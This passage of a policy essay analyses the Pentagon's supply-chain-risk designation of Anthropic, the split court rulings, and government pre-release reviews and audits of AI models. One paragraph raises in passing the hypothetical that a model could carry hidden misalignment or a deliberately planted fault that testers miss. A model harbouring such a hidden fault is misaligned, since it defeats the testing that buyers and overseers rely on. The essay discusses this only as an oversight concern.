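Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but pointed out that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without limits.

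Those threats are hard to reconcile, because they treat Claude as essential to national security and Anthropic as a danger to it. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. He formalized the designation on March 3 under two separate laws.

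Michael's four-page memo giving the reasons for the designation is dated March 2, three days after Hegseth announced it. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the company's behaviour had become increasingly hostile. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

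Anthropic had to sue in two courts because of the two laws. They reached opposite results.

| | District court, San Francisco, August 27 | Appeals court, Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | For Anthropic on nearly all claims | For the Pentagon, by 2 votes to 1 |
| What makes a company a supply-chain risk? | A risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system | What the company does, whatever its motive |
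| Was the evidence enough? | No, there was no articulable reason to expect sabotage | Yes, there was "ample support" |
| How much should judges defer? | Even the greatest deference couldn't fill the gap | More deference, because the question concerns national security |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and it relied instead on its distrust of the company. Lin held that a vendor doesn't become a potential adversary by asking questions or insisting on contract terms.

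She also found that Hegseth had skipped steps that the law requires. He had to determine in writing that no less intrusive measure would work, and to explain to Congress what he had considered. He wrote that nothing else would work, but the record contains no discussion of any alternative, including the obvious one of not renewing Anthropic's contracts. Moghaddassi, at the Social Security Administration, similarly compared his project only with doing nothing. The Pentagon's rules also require the risk assessment to come from its under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

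The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, had sided with the Pentagon early on, refusing in April to suspend the designation during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the military's AI supply during a war. They were comparing the two possible errors, much as the deployment threshold does. Their comparison leaves out harm to people outside the case, such as other vendors who might keep quiet about a fault in their own models for fear of the same treatment.

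Judge Gregory Katsas's September opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The law covers attempts to "manipulate" a system so as to "deny" its use, and the majority decided that neither word depends on motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk simply for being willing to enforce terms that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling confuses open licensing terms with hostile acts.

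### The same uncertainty, used both ways

At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI could itself justify the Pentagon's decision. "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable," Katsas said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Amodei had made nearly the same point about autonomous weapons, but he was arguing for restrictions on what the model does, while the judges saw its unreliability as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude the company that wanted those restrictions.

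Unpredictability alone can't explain why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic and kept its competitors, since it affects all of their models. Officials had approved Grok for classified systems despite specific warnings about it. A better version of the government's argument is that nobody can fully inspect a model, so its buyer has to rely on its maker's honesty. METR's review gives this some support. If specialists with access to Anthropic's internal report couldn't confidently rule out misalignment, the Pentagon's testers might also miss a fault planted on purpose.

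But this argument needs some evidence that Anthropic is less honest than other vendors. The appeals court seems to have recognised that the technical facts mattered, since it asked both sides whether Anthropic can affect its models before or after delivery, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Anthropic's evidence was that it can't affect a model after delivery, and that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new one before approving it. Nothing in the government's record contradicted this. Lin therefore thought the fear of sabotage had no basis, but the appeals court let the government win without evidence to contradict Anthropic's. In effect, Lin required the Pentagon to show that Anthropic was dangerous, while the appeals court required Anthropic to show that the Pentagon had no reasonable basis for thinking so.

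The September ruling may not last. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later, 17 former national security officials from both parties' administrations supported the request and called the Pentagon's process a "sham" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). The full court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

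The government has treated Anthropic inconsistently. In early September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic and the government were "in tune together". The next day Michael posted that Anthropic was still a designated supply-chain risk. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) also cites reports that the Pentagon's National Security Agency had been using Anthropic's Mythos model. Lin had treated the government's interest in Mythos as a sign that it didn't really fear sabotage.

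### The reviews that the government wants

An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to the most advanced AI models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement, so formally a company can still release its model if officials find nothing or don't finish their review.

On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company couldn't restore them until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. If that is right, a company has to satisfy officials before it releases a model, but it can't know what evidence would be enough. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose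 information about the framework.

A reasonable argument for this kind of check is that a government can test for some dangers that a company can't, because it has classified knowledge of weapons and of enemies' methods. It also suffers some of the harm if a model helps someone attack the country. But a secret standard is a poor way to use that knowledge. A developer that doesn't know why officials held back its last model can't easily fix the next one, and outsiders can't tell whether officials stopped a real danger or delayed a safe model for 19 days.

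The White House has been more open about what it wants from outside auditors. On September 29 President Trump signed an accord with AI companies containing voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027.

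Until then, the auditors will have no common standard to apply. They could still check, for instance, whether a company ran the tests it says it ran. But an auditor who found a gap would have trouble showing that it mattered, and the company could reply that it had broken no rule. METR's experience suggests that the standards should also cover what auditors may see and publish. Because the commitments are voluntary, an auditor's objection needn't stop a release. If the accord left the release decision with the company, the auditor would improve the evidence without changing the default.

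The administration therefore resists some reviews and requests others:

| Review | Who checks whom? | The administration's position |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon ATOs and tests | Government staff check government projects | Remove the "blockers"; a board can waive requirements that no statute imposes |
| Anthropic's usage limits | A company restricts the government | Rejected |
| Access before release | The government checks companies | Requested, and apparently enforced at times |
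| Outside audits | Private auditors check companies | Agreed with six companies |

The administration may welcome checks on companies and dislike checks on itself. That explanation fits the table well but is incomplete, because NSPM-11 makes assurance a pillar of national security policy and the Pentagon's September instruction requires its own staff to verify an AI capability before deploying it.

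Another explanation is that the harms differ. A company that releases a model to the public also gives it to criminals and foreign spies, and may not be able to undo the damage. The Pentagon can keep a document assistant on a closed network with trained users. It would then be consistent to set a higher deployment threshold for the assistant than for the public release. The argument doesn't extend to an autonomous weapon, which can kill people by mistake even if it has few users.

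Government officials can examine a model for up to 30 days before its release, and Hegseth wants the military to be able to use it within 30 days after release. If those officials shared their results, the Pentagon's reviewers would start with up to a month's evidence. They would still need their own tests, because a model that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon may misidentify a target.
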